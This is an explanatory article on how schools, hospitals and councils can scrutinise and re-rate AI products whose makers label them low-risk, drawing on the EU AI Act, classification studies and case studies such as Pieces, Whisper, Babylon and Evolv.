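# How schools, hospitals and councils can re-rate AI products that their makers call low-risk

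## Who decides that an AI product is low-risk

Schools, hospitals and councils now buy software that uses artificial intelligence to comment on pupils' essays, write up medical consultations and condense long case files. Much of it comes with a statement of how risky it is, usually written by the company behind the product and not reviewed by any outside body before the sale. A public body that disagrees can give the product a higher rating and handle it accordingly. The effect of that rating depends partly on the law. The most detailed law on the subject is the European Union's AI Act, whose rules for high-risk products the EU postponed in July 2026. The Act does not cover a council in Britain or a school district in the United States, but either may well be offered the same products with the same labels.

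### The companies behind a product

The two legal roles that matter most are provider and deployer. The European Commission's *Article 3* page defines a provider as an organisation that develops an AI system, or has one developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name, whether or not it charges money. A deployer uses the system under its own authority, which here means the school, hospital or council. The roles depend on what an organisation does, so a council that pays a contractor to build a chatbot and launches it under the council's name is both a provider and a deployer.

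The supply chain usually starts with a model maker, which trains a foundation model, a large model that can do many tasks and that other companies build on. OpenAI's GPT models and Google's Gemini are examples, and the EU's legal term for them is "general-purpose AI model". A product company adds its own instructions, screens and data connections to the model and sells the result under its own name, which makes it the provider of the product. The public body may buy the product through a reseller. In EU terms the reseller is a distributor, or an importer if it brings in a product that carries the name of a company outside the EU. Some firms fill two of these roles.

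The product company therefore answers for the risk label, although it probably did not train the model, and the reseller's salesperson may know little about either. Buyers can also mistake a statement about the model for a statement about the product. According to *AI Act* (2025), a briefing by the European Parliament's research service updated in October 2026, the Act regulates AI systems by the risks they pose and general-purpose models by their capabilities. When a company advertises a compliant foundation model, a school learns almost nothing about whether the product is fit to mark essays.

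### Three example products

Three invented products will serve as examples from here on. All of them run on a foundation model from another company.

A secondary school is considering an essay-feedback assistant. Pupils paste in a draft and get comments on structure, argument and style. The provider calls it low-risk because teachers still give the marks, and the terms of use forbid using it for grading.

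A hospital is considering an AI product that writes consultation notes. It listens to the doctor and patient and drafts a note, which the doctor edits and signs. The provider calls it an administrative aid and says it is not a medical device.

A council is considering a case-note summariser for its social workers. The product turns years of notes about a family into a page to read before a visit. The provider says the product only prepares information and people make all the decisions.

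None of these claims is absurd, and any of them might turn out to be right.

### What a low-risk label can be

EU law has no class called "low-risk". The overview on the European Commission's *AI Act* page lists four levels: unacceptable risk, which the Act bans, high risk, limited risk, and minimal or no risk. A company that calls its product low-risk may mean either of the bottom two. It may also mean that the product does a job on the Act's list of high-risk uses but qualifies for an exemption, or it may have no legal class in mind. Buyers can ask the company which it means.

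Buyers meet labels of at least five kinds:

| Label | Who issues it | Who checks it before sale |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act class | The provider | Nobody, for most uses in schools and councils |
| Medical device class | The manufacturer, following device law | An outside body for the higher classes, mostly nobody for the lowest |
| Registry entry | The provider, about its own product | Nobody |
| Terms of use that exclude sensitive uses | The provider or the model maker | Nobody |
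| Sales claim | The provider or a reseller | Nobody |

The provider assesses whether its own product is high-risk under the AI Act, although the Act's class looks the most official of these. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) describe two routes into the high-risk class. The first covers products under EU safety legislation, such as medical devices, and AI that serves as a safety component of such a product, but only where that legislation requires a third-party assessment. The second covers uses listed in Annex III of the Act, including exam scoring and some decisions about access to public services. On either route, the Act's national regulators, called market surveillance authorities, supervise the provider's assessment but do not approve the result in advance.

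Even a provider that accepts that its product is high-risk will usually assess the product itself. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), which amended the Act, notes in its recitals that under Annex III, outside assessors currently work only on biometric systems, such as face recognition. So an exam-marking product that its maker calls high-risk could reach a school without any independent body having examined it.

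A product's legal risk class depends on its intended purpose, which the law defines as the use the provider describes in its instructions, sales material and technical documents. So the provider writes most of the evidence it uses to classify its own product. The Act defines risk more broadly, as the likelihood of a harm combined with its severity. Both depend a good deal on the pupils, patients or families affected, whom the provider has usually never met. A product can therefore be in the correct legal class and still be risky in a particular school.

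Medical device classes work somewhat differently, because an outside body must assess many devices before they go on sale. The note-writer's provider has avoided that assessment by saying that its product is not a device, which is also the company's own judgement.

Under Article 6(3) of the Act, a provider may declare that a system on the Annex III list is not high-risk. ADVANT Nctm's *The Commission's new guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems*, a law firm's summary, gives document sorting and other purely preparatory work as examples. A provider that uses this exemption must write down its reasoning before the sale and enter the product in a public EU database. The 2026 amendment reduced what the entry must contain but kept the duty to register, and the European Parliament and Council called registration "crucial" for market surveillance and public accountability. The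 entry records the provider's own conclusion, though it can look like an approval. National authorities can demand the reasoning behind it, while a school or council would have to ask the provider and might not get an answer.

Under the European Commission's draft, terms of use that rule out high-risk uses do not keep a product out of the high-risk class if the provider's examples or marketing promote those uses. For example, the clause against grading would not keep the essay-feedback assistant out of that class if the brochure showed a teacher copying its scores into a mark book. If a company presents a general-purpose assistant as good for almost anything and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses, the Commission would treat those uses as part of the assistant's intended purpose.

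The exclusion clause can still benefit the provider. Under the amended Article 25, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a provider must normally help a customer who turns its product into a high-risk one, for instance by handing over technical documents. A provider that has clearly ruled out such a change does not have to provide this help.

Sales claims are the least precise kind of label, and "safe for schools" may mean anything. Copies are still worth keeping, because promotional material counts in law as evidence of what the product is for.

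### Three meanings of reclassification

People use the word "reclassification" for three different acts, and the difference matters because one of them leaves the product's legal status alone.

The first is a deployer's own rating. The hospital can decide, without anyone's permission, to treat the note-writer as if it were high-risk, so it tests the product, limits where doctors may use it and monitors the drafts. This doesn't change the legal class the provider chose or give the provider new duties under the Act. From here on, "reclassification" and "re-rating" mean a deployer's own rating unless otherwise stated.

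Suppose the school begins to set end-of-year grades from the assistant's comments, which the provider never intended. Grading can be a high-risk use. Under the rules on the European Commission's *Article 25* page, an organisation that changes a system's purpose in a way that makes it high-risk legally becomes the provider. The same happens if it puts its own name on a product that is already high-risk, or substantially modifies one. Judging a product more cautiously than its maker does changes nothing in law, but a school that extends the product's use may take on the maker's duties, perhaps without any of its staff noticing.

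The regulator takes the third step. The European Commission's *Article 80* page describes a procedure that begins when a market surveillance authority has sufficient reason to think that a provider wrongly used the exemption filter. The authority must then evaluate the system against the filter's conditions and the Commission's guidelines. If it finds the system high-risk, it orders the provider to bring it into line with the Act and may set a deadline. If the product is also used outside the country, the authority informs the Commission and the other member states. The provider must correct every affected system it has made available in the EU, so one finding can help deployers who never complained. A provider faces fines if it misses the deadline or if it chose the wrong class to escape the requirements.

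Article 80 covers only providers that admit their product is on the Annex III list but claim the exemption. If a provider says its product was never on the list, as the maker of the note-writer might, an authority would probably have to rely on its more general powers.

### The EU timetable

The AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, but its parts start to apply on different dates. The high-risk rules were due to apply to Annex III uses on 2 August 2026 and to regulated products, such as medical devices, a year later. The amending regulation took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the Annex III deadline. It postponed the rules for Annex III uses to 2 December 2027 and those for regulated products to 2 August 2028.

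The European Parliament and Council attributed the delay to late technical standards and to delays in setting up the national authorities that are supposed to enforce the rules. Most of the standards are still missing. According to the European Parliament's briefing, the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and by October 2026 they had published one harmonised standard, on quality management at AI providers.

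For now, then, buyers rely on labels that are not backed by any high-risk duty. The Future of Life Institute's *Article 6* page gives the same two postponed dates for the classification rule. A provider that calls its product "not high-risk" today is applying a test that does not yet bind it, and one that says "high-risk and compliant" is claiming to meet requirements that have not started. The regulator's power to overturn a label has formally applied since 2 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Article 80* page. But the regulator has to judge labels against the exemption rule, which does not apply until December 2027, so the power seems unlikely to have much effect before then. Data protection law applies in the meantime, as do most of the Act's outright bans.

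The delay also covers deployers' duties. From 2 December 2027, certain deployers of Annex III systems must assess the effects on people's fundamental rights before they start using the product. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the Commission is collecting comments on a draft template for this assessment until 15 January 2027. A product requires the assessment only if it is classed as high-risk, so a "not high-risk" label spares the council an assessment and the provider its paperwork, which gives both a reason to keep the label.

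The Act has a grace period from its high-risk rules for systems already on the market when those rules begin. The European Parliament and Council clarified in 2026 that the grace period covers a whole type and model, and it depends on when the first unit went on sale or into service in the EU. A council could buy the case-note summariser in 2029 and still get a product under the grace period, provided that its maker first sold it in 2026 and has not significantly changed the design since. The regulation's recital gives no example of a significant change, so it seems unclear whether replacing the product's underlying foundation model would count. For systems meant for public authorities, the grace period ends on 2 August 2030, according to the European Commission's draft.

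The guidelines on applying the classification rule are late too. The Act required them by 2 February 2026, but the European Commission did not publish a draft until 19 May. Businesses had until 23 July to comment, according to Osborne Clarke's *European Commission publishes draft AI Act guidelines on high-risk classification* (2026), a law firm's notice. Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026*, a post by a compliance vendor, reports that the Commission promised a final text by the end of the year. There was no sign of that text by early December 2026, and the European Commission's *General principles for classification of high-risk AI systems* page still referred readers to the draft. For now, a provider that wants to support its label with the guidelines can cite only that draft. Even the final guidelines would not be binding, since only the Court of Justice of the European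 Union can settle what the Act means.

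## Deciding whether a low-risk label deserves doubt

A school can't investigate every product it buys, and many low-risk labels are right. It has to choose which labels to check, based on how likely each one is to be wrong and how much harm would result if it were.

### What the provider knows and what nobody knows

The provider usually knows far more about the product than the buyer. The company behind the note-writer may have test results that show how often a draft leaves out a symptom. It has the failure reports from other hospitals and knows when it last changed the underlying model. The hospital has seen a demonstration and a brochure. The AI Act will eventually narrow this gap for high-risk products by requiring their providers to tell deployers about accuracy and known limits. A provider that calls its product low-risk avoids that duty, so the buyer doesn't get some of the information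 it would need to check the label.

Neither the provider nor the buyer knows how often the product will make mistakes in the buyer's own work. A general model's error rate depends on the material it works on, and the provider has not tried the product on this hospital's patients or this council's files. If social workers' notes are full of local abbreviations and half-finished sentences, good results on tidy notes from elsewhere don't show how often the summariser would leave out a line about an earlier injury.

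The product company may also know little about the foundation model it has built on. Since 2023, a group of researchers based mainly at Stanford, MIT and Princeton has scored model makers on how much they disclose, using 100 yes-or-no criteria. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), the latest edition, reports an average score of 41 out of 100 across 13 companies, down from 58 the year before. IBM got 95, while xAI and Midjourney got 14 each. The average may have fallen partly because the researchers made several criteria stricter, but some companies also stopped publishing things they had published before.

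These gaps make a low-risk label harder to check. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) gave six companies, including OpenAI and Google, no points for disclosing basic information about their models, such as size and components, according to the project's own summary. Most companies publish test results, but often with too little detail for outsiders to repeat the tests. No company adequately disclosed how far its training data overlapped with the tests, so a high test score may partly reflect questions the model had already seen. The index measures openness, not safety. A model from a company that discloses little may still work well, but a company that builds a product on it will struggle to show this.

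### Used cars and AI products

Akerlof's *The Market for "Lemons"* (1970) is the classic account of markets like this. Its main example is used cars, and "lemon" is American slang for a bad one. Suppose a good car is worth £8,000 to a buyer and a lemon £4,000, and half the cars on sale are lemons. A buyer who can't tell them apart will offer at most the average, £6,000. Owners who want £7,000 for a good car then keep it. This raises the share of lemons and lowers offers again, in the worst case until only lemons are left.

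George Akerlof shared the 2001 economics prize with Michael Spence and Joseph Stiglitz, who had studied two ways to solve the problem (Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences, 2001). Spence studied signalling, in which the seller of a good car does something that would cost the seller of a lemon too much, such as offering a two-year guarantee. Stiglitz worked on screening, in which the less informed side sets terms that lead the other side to reveal what it knows. For example, an insurer offers a cheaper policy with a larger excess, and careful drivers tend to choose it.

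A low-risk label is a weak signal, because a provider can attach it to a bad product about as easily as to a good one. Fines for deliberate misclassification should discourage false labels, but probably not by much until the postponed high-risk rules start. Screening looks more promising. A council could require bidders to let it try the summariser on old case files first. A company that expects poor results then has more reason to drop out, so the council learns something from which companies stay in, even before the trial starts.

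Buyers should still be careful about which signals they accept. *When Life Gives You AI, Will You Turn It Into A Market for Lemons?*, a 2026 experiment, simulates a market for AI systems that includes lemons that match the good systems on measured accuracy but are worse in another respect. A buyer who compared only accuracy scores would miss them.

The analogy with used cars fails in several places. Akerlof's seller knows whether the car is a lemon, whereas an AI provider may not know how its product will do in a particular school, and so can't signal this to the buyer. The car also stays much the same after the sale, while the provider of an AI product can change it overnight. The buyer of a lemon pays for the repairs, but when a council buys a bad summariser, much of the harm falls on families who had no part in the purchase, so the council has a weaker motive to be suspicious.

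In Akerlof's "The Market for 'Lemons'", buyers know that they may be getting a bad car, so they offer less. Public bodies may instead believe a low-risk label, in which case a provider that tests carefully and admits to a high risk can lose the contract to a rival that does neither.

### Four ways a label misleads

**The provider misapplied the rule.** For *Assessing High-risk Artificial Intelligence* (December 2025), the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights (FRA) interviewed providers and deployers of AI in sensitive areas. One interviewee considered a system not high-risk because it processed no personal data. Another thought the safeguards in place had removed all the risk. Neither reason is a test in the Act, so neither would justify a low-risk label, even if the interviewees were sincere and their products harmless.

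**The provider drew the intended purpose narrowly.** The European Commission's draft guidelines distinguish a product's intended purpose from "reasonably foreseeable misuse", which falls outside it. So a provider that clearly and consistently rules out grading may keep its essay-feedback assistant out of the high-risk class, even if it is easy to foresee that teachers will copy the scores. In a related argument, one provider told FRA that its test of young children's reading was a narrow procedural task within a larger system. That argument may fail under the final guidelines, because the draft requires components that jointly influence a decision to be assessed as one system, according to *Guidelines support providers with 'high-risk' AI self-assessments*, a news item from the law firm Pinsent Masons.

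**The label is legally correct, but the rule doesn't cover the harm that matters locally.** Even if the note-writer isn't a medical device and isn't on the Annex III list, it may make more mistakes when a patient has a strong accent or speaks through an interpreter. That could be the main risk for a hospital where a third of consultations involve an interpreter. Complaining to a regulator about the product's class would achieve nothing, because the class is correct.

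**A low-risk label that was once correct can become outdated when the product or its use changes.** The provider might replace the foundation model or add a button that rates each family's level of need. Or the product might stay the same while the council starts using its summaries to decide who gets help.

A buyer can find a misapplied rule by comparing the provider's reasoning with the law. To find a purpose that is stated too narrowly, the buyer can compare the terms with the brochure and with how staff will use the product. Finding local harm requires a test on local cases, and finding an outdated label requires someone to keep checking it after the purchase.

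### How often people get the class wrong

No one seems to have published a count of how many AI products on the market carry the wrong risk label. Researchers have studied how people and software classify AI systems, which gives some idea of how hard classification is.

The most direct test is small and dates from before the Act was final. In *Tough Decisions?* (2023), Hanif, Constantino and colleagues asked 16 people, seven of them with legal training, to sort eight AI systems into the draft Act's four classes. Four of the systems were obvious cases mentioned in the draft, such as a spam filter. On these, participants gave 21 right answers out of 32 (66%) without help and 23 out of 32 (72%) with a decision tree, a difference of only two answers. On the harder cases, agreement between participants was only a little better than chance, and the tree made it worse. One of those cases was automatic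 speech transcription, which is close to what the hospital's note-writer does.

In *Self-Service or Not?*, Schnitzer, Hoeving and Zillner (2026) used the law's final text and a larger group. Their 78 participants, employees of a big industrial company, classified AI systems with an online tool, but the study did not measure accuracy. Of the 67 who worked unobserved, 21 said they had trouble with particular questions, most often the one about whether another EU product law required an outside assessment. In the 11 observed sessions, several people answered the questions on banned practices by imagining how someone might misuse the system, though the questions were about its intended use. That often led to the wrong class, and because this mistake makes a label too strict, confusion about the law doesn't always favour the provider.

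FRA's interviews are more relevant to schools and councils, since they covered education and public benefits. FRA held 38 interviews in five countries, according to the Agence Europe news report *European Union Agency for Fundamental Rights calls for better assessment of impact*. Some people discussing the same system put it in different risk classes. None of the providers or deployers of potentially high-risk systems assessed effects on fundamental rights in a structured way. The interviews took place between summer 2024 and early 2025, before the Commission had issued any guidance on classification, so some of the confusion may have cleared up since. A sample this small can't give an error rate either, but it includes a case very like the council's. Two people working on a system that transcribes and summarises conversations with benefits applicants thought it was high-risk because it would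 contribute to decisions, whereas the provider of the council's summariser calls its similar product low-risk.

Two German studies tried to count how many systems fall into each class. The earlier one, *AI Act: Risk Classification of AI Systems from a Practical Perspective* (2023), is out of date because it used drafts of the Act. In it, the initiative appliedAI classified 106 systems for ordinary business functions such as marketing and accounting. It rated 18% high-risk and 42% low-risk, and could not classify the other 40%. The true share of high-risk systems in that sample could therefore have been anywhere from 18% to 58%. The 40% is not an error rate, though it is sometimes quoted as one. Based on its talks with EU institutions, appliedAI thought that most of the unclear cases might turn out to be low-risk.

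The later study, *Risky Business or Safe Bets?* (2026), came from a sister organisation, appliedAI Institute for Europe, and used the final Act. Five language models classified the products of 628 German startups from public descriptions, and two people checked every result. They could not settle the class of 69 startups. Of the other 559, about 25% had at least one high-risk product, 26% had only transparency duties, such as telling users that they are dealing with AI, and 48% were low-risk. In 2021 the European Commission had expected 5% to 15% of AI applications to be high-risk.

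The two figures are not quite comparable. The study counted each startup by its riskiest product, which raises the share, and ignored the Article 6(3) exemption, which would lower it. Still, many of these products seem hard to classify from the sales material alone, because the same document-analysis tool might be high-risk in a personnel department and low-risk in marketing.

Software that classifies AI products has the same limitation. *AI Act Evaluation Benchmark*, a dataset published in 2026, tests how well an AI system can assign a risk class to a product from a short description of its role, domain, input data and intended use. On high-risk cases, the system scored 0.85 out of 1 on F1, a measure that accounts for both missed cases and false alarms. It had much more trouble distinguishing limited from minimal risk. A school could use such a tool for a first opinion, but if the provider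 wrote the description, the tool's rating won't reflect anything the provider left out.

*Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act*, a 2026 paper, points out that classification under the exemption requires a judgement about the concrete probability of significant harm. A provider with no data from real schools or councils can only guess at that probability.

### The provider's side

Providers have honest reasons to resist a high-risk label. Studies for the Commission's 2021 impact assessment estimated that a firm of 50 people would spend €216,000 to €319,000 on compliance for one product in the first year. The median startup in the appliedAI Institute's sample had raised less than €2.5 million, whatever its risk class. The label can also put customers off. appliedAI reported in 2023 that, according to vendors, companies were already very reluctant to use AI that might turn out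 to be high-risk, years before any high-risk rules applied.

Rating products as riskier than they are also harms buyers. A hospital that treats every product as dangerous will have its few experts reviewing spam filters, while its doctors stay late typing notes that software could have drafted. False alarms are easy to produce. Before the human check, the appliedAI Institute's software put 49 of the 270 low-risk startups in the high-risk class. It missed none of the high-risk startups, but the reviewers saw its answers before giving their own and may have been swayed by them.

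Wesley Horion, a lawyer at Pinsent Masons, argues that self-assessment is not a loophole, because the EU deliberately chose it to limit paperwork and avoid routine outside checks. He also argues that it increases the risk to providers, who have to answer for the result. This seems a fair account of what lawmakers intended. FRA accepts that the system works this way but warns that providers could use the exemption to avoid the safeguards, and that catching them will depend on effective oversight. Until the regulators are operating, the buyer may be the only one who checks a provider's assessment.

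### When a review pays

A rough calculation can help a deployer decide whether a check is worth the money. The numbers in this example are invented. "High-risk" here means that the deployer would rate the product high-risk if it knew all the facts, whatever its legal class.

Suppose 30% of 1,000 products of one type, or 300, are truly high-risk. Providers label 60% of those low-risk, which makes 180 wrong labels. They also label 98% of the other 700 low-risk, which makes 686 right ones. Of the 866 low-risk labels, 180, or 21%, are wrong. A low-risk label therefore reduces the chance that a product is high-risk only modestly, from 30% to 21%.

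Suppose a review costs £5,000 and avoids an average loss of £50,000 when the label is wrong. The review breaks even when the chance of a wrong label is £5,000 divided by £50,000, or 10%. At 21%, each £5,000 review avoids about £10,400 in losses on average.

The answer depends heavily on the assumptions:

| Change to the example | Chance that a low-risk label is wrong | Review pays above | Worth reviewing? |
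|---|---|---|---|
| None | 21% | 10% | Yes |
| Only 10% of products are high-risk | 6% | 10% | No |
| Providers label only 20% of high-risk products low-risk | 8% | 10% | No |
| Providers label 80% of the other products low-risk, not 98% | 24% | 10% | Yes |
| The review catches only half of the wrong labels | 21% | 20% | Barely |
| A wrong label costs £20,000 | 21% | 25% | No |
| Only 10% are high-risk, but a wrong label costs £500,000 | 6% | 1% | Yes |

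The share of products that are high-risk matters a great deal, and it is the only input with published estimates. With the other numbers unchanged, a share of 15%, the top of the Commission's range, gives a 10% chance that the label is wrong, and the review roughly breaks even. The 25% share from the German startups gives a 17% chance, and the review is clearly worth its cost. Neither figure describes schools or hospitals, so a buyer should use the share for the type of product in question if one is available. In appliedAI's 2023 sample, nine of the ten systems for personnel departments were high-risk. If that held for recruitment software in general, a low-risk label on such a product would be wrong about 85% of the time.

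No study has measured how often providers mislabel high-risk products as low-risk. The loss from a wrong label is also hard to put in pounds, for example when an allergy is missing from a consultation note or a child is left in danger. A public body that counts only its own costs will review too little.

A buyer can start by spending half a day reading the brochure, the terms and the provider's reasoning, which might cost £200. Even if this check caught only one wrong label in four, it would be worth the money whenever the chance of a wrong label was above 1.6%. So nearly every product that affects pupils, patients or families deserves this check, and the full review can wait until there is a reason to do one.

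### Warning signs

Any one of these is reason enough for a full review:

- The provider can't name the rule behind its label, or gives a reason that isn't in the law, such as "it uses no personal data".
- The label depends on a person making the final decision, and that person will rarely have time to check the output.
- The brochure or the demonstration shows a use that the terms forbid.
- The product scores, ranks or rates individual people, even as a side feature.
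- The provider won't name the foundation model, or doesn't promise to tell customers when it changes.
- All the test results come from people or records unlike the local ones.
- The provider has updated the product since it wrote the label, or staff have found a new use for it.
- A mistake could seriously hurt someone before anyone noticed it.

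## Cases in which providers' assurances failed

Hospitals, schools and cities have bought or built AI products whose makers' assurances later proved wrong, or at least doubtful. Six of these cases are documented well enough to trace from the promise to the outcome. Only one, Babylon's symptom checker, involved a formal risk class. The other five involved claims of accuracy, safety or usefulness, which a company can make about a product in any class. The evidence also varies, because researchers and auditors measured some of the failures, while two cases ended in settlements in which the company admitted nothing.

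### Pieces and the one-in-100,000 claim

Pieces Technologies, a company in Dallas, sells software that drafts summaries of hospital patients' records for doctors and nurses. According to the law firm Troutman (2024), Pieces' website gave two rates for hallucinations, which are made-up statements that appear as fact in a model's output. The "critical hallucination rate" was below 0.001% and the "severe hallucination rate" was below one in 100,000, which is the same number.

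At least four major Texas hospitals used the product, and Pieces said it had produced more than 5.4 million summaries for its customers, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Texas attorney general, Pieces Technologies settle allegations of inaccurate generative AI advertising*. If the advertised rate was right, fewer than 54 of those summaries contained a severe hallucination. It is unclear how much the advertised figures influenced the hospitals' decisions to buy the product.

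The Texas attorney general challenged the rate and announced a settlement with Pieces in September 2024. His press release, *Attorney General Ken Paxton Reaches Settlement in First-of-its-Kind Healthcare Generative AI Investigation* (2024), referred to allegations of false and misleading statements. The settlement used milder wording, quoted in the law firm Kelley Drye's summary, *The Eyes of Texas are on AI*. The state found the rate "likely inaccurate" and alleged that the advertising "may have violated" Texas consumer law. Pieces now has to explain clearly what its figures mean or get an outside auditor to back them up. It paid no civil penalty, although the law allows up to $10,000 per violation, according to Privacy World's *Texas Attorney General Settles with Healthcare AI Firm Over False Claims* (2024).

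Pieces told the HIPAA Journal that it "vigorously denies any wrongdoing" and still believes its rate was accurate. No court ruled on the question, and the settlement did not establish the true rate. The claim was therefore unsupported and may have been false, but it was not proven false.

A hospital could hardly have checked the number on its own. To be 95% confident that the rate was below one in 100,000, it would have had to review about 300,000 summaries without finding a single severe error. But it could have asked Pieces, without a regulator's involvement, what counted as "severe" and how many summaries somebody had compared with the patients' records. The second answer would have shown whether the company had checked an enormous number of summaries or reached the figure some other way.

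### Whisper in medical consultations

Whisper is a speech recognition model that OpenAI released in 2022 and that many other companies build into their products. OpenAI promoted it as close to human accuracy, but on the information page for a later version, *Whisper large-v3-turbo*, the company recommends against using the model in "high-risk domains like decision-making contexts". OpenAI also warns that Whisper may write down words nobody spoke, and strongly recommends testing the model in the setting where it will be used.

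Hospitals bought products based on Whisper anyway. Burke and Schellmann's Associated Press investigation, *Researchers say an AI-powered transcription tool used in hospitals invents things* (2024), reported that more than 30,000 clinicians and 40 health systems had started using a tool from Nabla. The company had trained its version of Whisper further on medical language and estimated that the tool had transcribed 7 million visits. Doctors had to edit and approve each note, but Nabla erased the recordings for what it called "data safety reasons", so a doctor who doubted a sentence could not check it against the audio.

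The main evidence against Whisper is an experiment reported in *Careless Whisper* (Koenecke, Choi and colleagues, 2024). The researchers took nearly 40 hours of interviews with 437 people, some of whom had aphasia, a language disorder that often follows a stroke. They cut the recordings into 13,140 clips of about ten seconds and ran them through Whisper in April and May 2023. Because invented text tended to change from one run to the next, they picked out clips whose two transcripts differed and contained more words than the speaker had said, then checked those by hand.

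Researchers found invented text in 187 of the clips transcribed by Whisper, or 1.4%. The rate was 1.7% for speakers with aphasia and 1.2% for the others. Long pauses seem to be part of the reason, since clips with more silence were more likely to produce invented text. Of the faulty transcripts, 38% contained something the researchers considered harmful, such as violence, a made-up relative or a made-up illness. Burke and Schellmann reported that Whisper invented a drug called "hyperactivated antibiotics" when transcribing one recording.

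A 15-minute consultation is 90 ten-second clips long. If consultations were like these interviews, a rate of 1.4% would mean that the 2023 version of Whisper added about one invented passage to each transcript on average. This estimate may not hold for consultations, because they have different pauses and a good product does more than pass on Whisper's raw output. But 1.4% is probably too low for the interviews themselves, because the method missed any hallucination that came out the same both times.

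OpenAI improved Whisper fairly quickly. When Koenecke and colleagues ran the 187 clips again in December 2023, only 12 still produced hallucinations. They found no comparable errors when they tested speech recognition products from Google, Amazon, Microsoft and two smaller companies on the same clips. That comparison favours the competitors, because the researchers had selected the clips for Whisper's mistakes, and other models might make mistakes on different clips.

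Nabla's defence has the same weakness. Nabla said it had spent three years and $5 million on its own model, which was based on Whisper but trained on 7,000 hours of medical recordings. A few days after the Associated Press story, Nabla (2024) reported that it had run the 187 clips through this model and that it was "immune" to the problems in the study. This is decent evidence that Nabla had fixed the known errors, but it doesn't show how often the model makes new ones in real consultations. Nobody has shown that a Nabla note harmed a patient, but it would be hard for an outsider to find out because the recordings are gone and consultations are confidential.

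Whisper itself still has the problem in 2026. In *Whisper Hallucination Detection and Mitigation via Hidden Representation Steering and Sparse AutoEncoders*, Aparin, Popov and colleagues (2026) played it sounds that contained no speech. The large-v3 version wrote text for 87% of them, which the researchers reduced to 27% by adjusting the model's internal signals. These figures aren't comparable with the 1.4%, because most of a consultation is speech, but they show what can happen in the silences. *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination* (2026) adds that developers have trained other speech models on Whisper's transcripts, so products that don't carry Whisper's name may have the same defect.

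A hospital that knew the product was based on Whisper could have found OpenAI's warning in a few minutes, which is a practical reason to ask for the name of the foundation model. The hospital could then have recorded a few staged consultations with long pauses, such as when the doctor examines the patient, and compared the transcripts with the audio. Nabla would have had to keep the recordings during the trial, and a hospital considering a note-writer should probably insist on that.

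### Babylon's symptom checker

The British company Babylon Health made a chatbot that asked patients about their symptoms, suggested possible causes and told them where to get help. The chatbot is older than today's foundation-model products, but it is the only one of the six cases in which the product's formal class mattered. Babylon sold it as a class I medical device, the lowest class, which manufacturers mostly declare for themselves.

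The British guidance *Appendix 1 symptom checkers* puts symptom checkers in class I unless they "allow direct diagnosis", which moves them up to class IIa. A company's claim that its product helps clinicians diagnose patients can be enough to put it in class IIa. For products used by the public, naming a likely condition may be enough. According to Medical Brief, a news digest, Babylon stated in its disclaimers that its chatbot's answers were not diagnoses or medical advice. Yet the chatbot could tell a user with chest pain, "You could be having a heart attack." A buyer who compared that message with the disclaimers would have had good reason to ask how Babylon had settled on class I.

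The National Health Service (NHS) tried the checker in its 111 service, which gives medical advice by telephone. IE CGC's *Case Study 1 Babylon Health*, a university case study, reports that the trial rested partly on a study written entirely by Babylon's own staff. The NHS also ran the checker on every serious incident reported in the trial area, and the checker sent the patient to suitable care each time. The NHS does not seem to have published the details of this test. Even a perfect score on past incidents is fairly weak evidence of how the checker would perform for the thousands of ordinary patients who would use the service, some of whom would describe a serious illness in an unusual way.

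The doubts came mainly from David Watkins, a consultant oncologist who spent several years posting videos of what he said were dangerous answers from Babylon's symptom checker. After a meeting with him in October 2020, two senior officials at Britain's medical devices regulator wrote to him that it had concerns about the checker and was exploring how to address them, according to Patient Safety Learning's *Regulator reveals 'concerns' over Babylon's 'chatbot'*. The letter became public in March 2021, when Lintern (2021) also covered it in *Regulator has concerns over symptom checker app*. The regulator does not appear to have published any finding that class I was wrong. Babylon said that results could vary because each symptom a user selects changes the likelihood of many diseases.

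These problems would have been easy to find earlier. Watkins apparently needed no more access than a patient has. A hospital could have written 50 short descriptions of heart attacks and other emergencies, changed one detail at a time and noted when the advice changed. The evidence for the checker was also thin. Undark's *Medical Advice From a Bot* pointed out that no peer-reviewed randomised trial had tested it on real patients, although thousands of people were already using it every day.

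### Evolv's weapons scanners

Evolv Technologies makes walk-through scanners that use AI to detect weapons. The scanners don't run on a foundation model, but any school buying AI may hear similar sales claims. In November 2024 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which acts against deceptive advertising, alleged that several of Evolv's claims were false or unsupported, including that its scanners would detect all weapons, ignore harmless objects and cut labour costs by 70% compared with metal detectors.

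Many schools believed Evolv's assurances. The FTC counted the company's scanners in more than 800 schools in 40 states, and school systems made up half of its business. Customers usually signed contracts lasting several years. Baltimore's public schools agreed to pay $5.46 million over four years while the FTC was still investigating Evolv's marketing, according to Government Technology.

The scanners' performance in schools had already cast doubt on the claims. The FTC's complaint alleges that in October 2022 a scanner missed a seven-inch knife that was then used to stab a student. School officials responded by making the system more sensitive, and the false alarm rate rose to 50%. If that means half of all pupils, a school of 1,000 would have to stop 500 every morning, and the staff needed to do so would use up most of the promised savings. In 2023 Evolv introduced a new setting to catch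 more knives, but told customers that it would still miss some and cause more false alarms.

The settlement bans Evolv from misrepresenting what its scanners can do. It also let certain schools cancel contracts signed between April 2022 and June 2023. All five commissioners voted to bring the case, though one objected to the right to cancel (Holyoak, 2024, *Holyoak concurring dissenting statement regarding Evolv*). Evolv paid no fine and admitted no guilt. The company said it was pleased that the FTC "did not challenge the fundamental effectiveness of our technology", according to the PYMNTS news report *FTC*. This is a fair but limited point, because the case was about whether Evolv could support its claims, and scanners that miss some knives may still find guns.

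Some customers were satisfied. *Schools Stick With Evolv After FTC Action* (Cera and Koppelman) reports that one customer said he would keep the scanners and hoped to buy more. He may be right about his own site, or he may not know what the scanners have missed, since a school only learns about a missed knife if someone finds it later.

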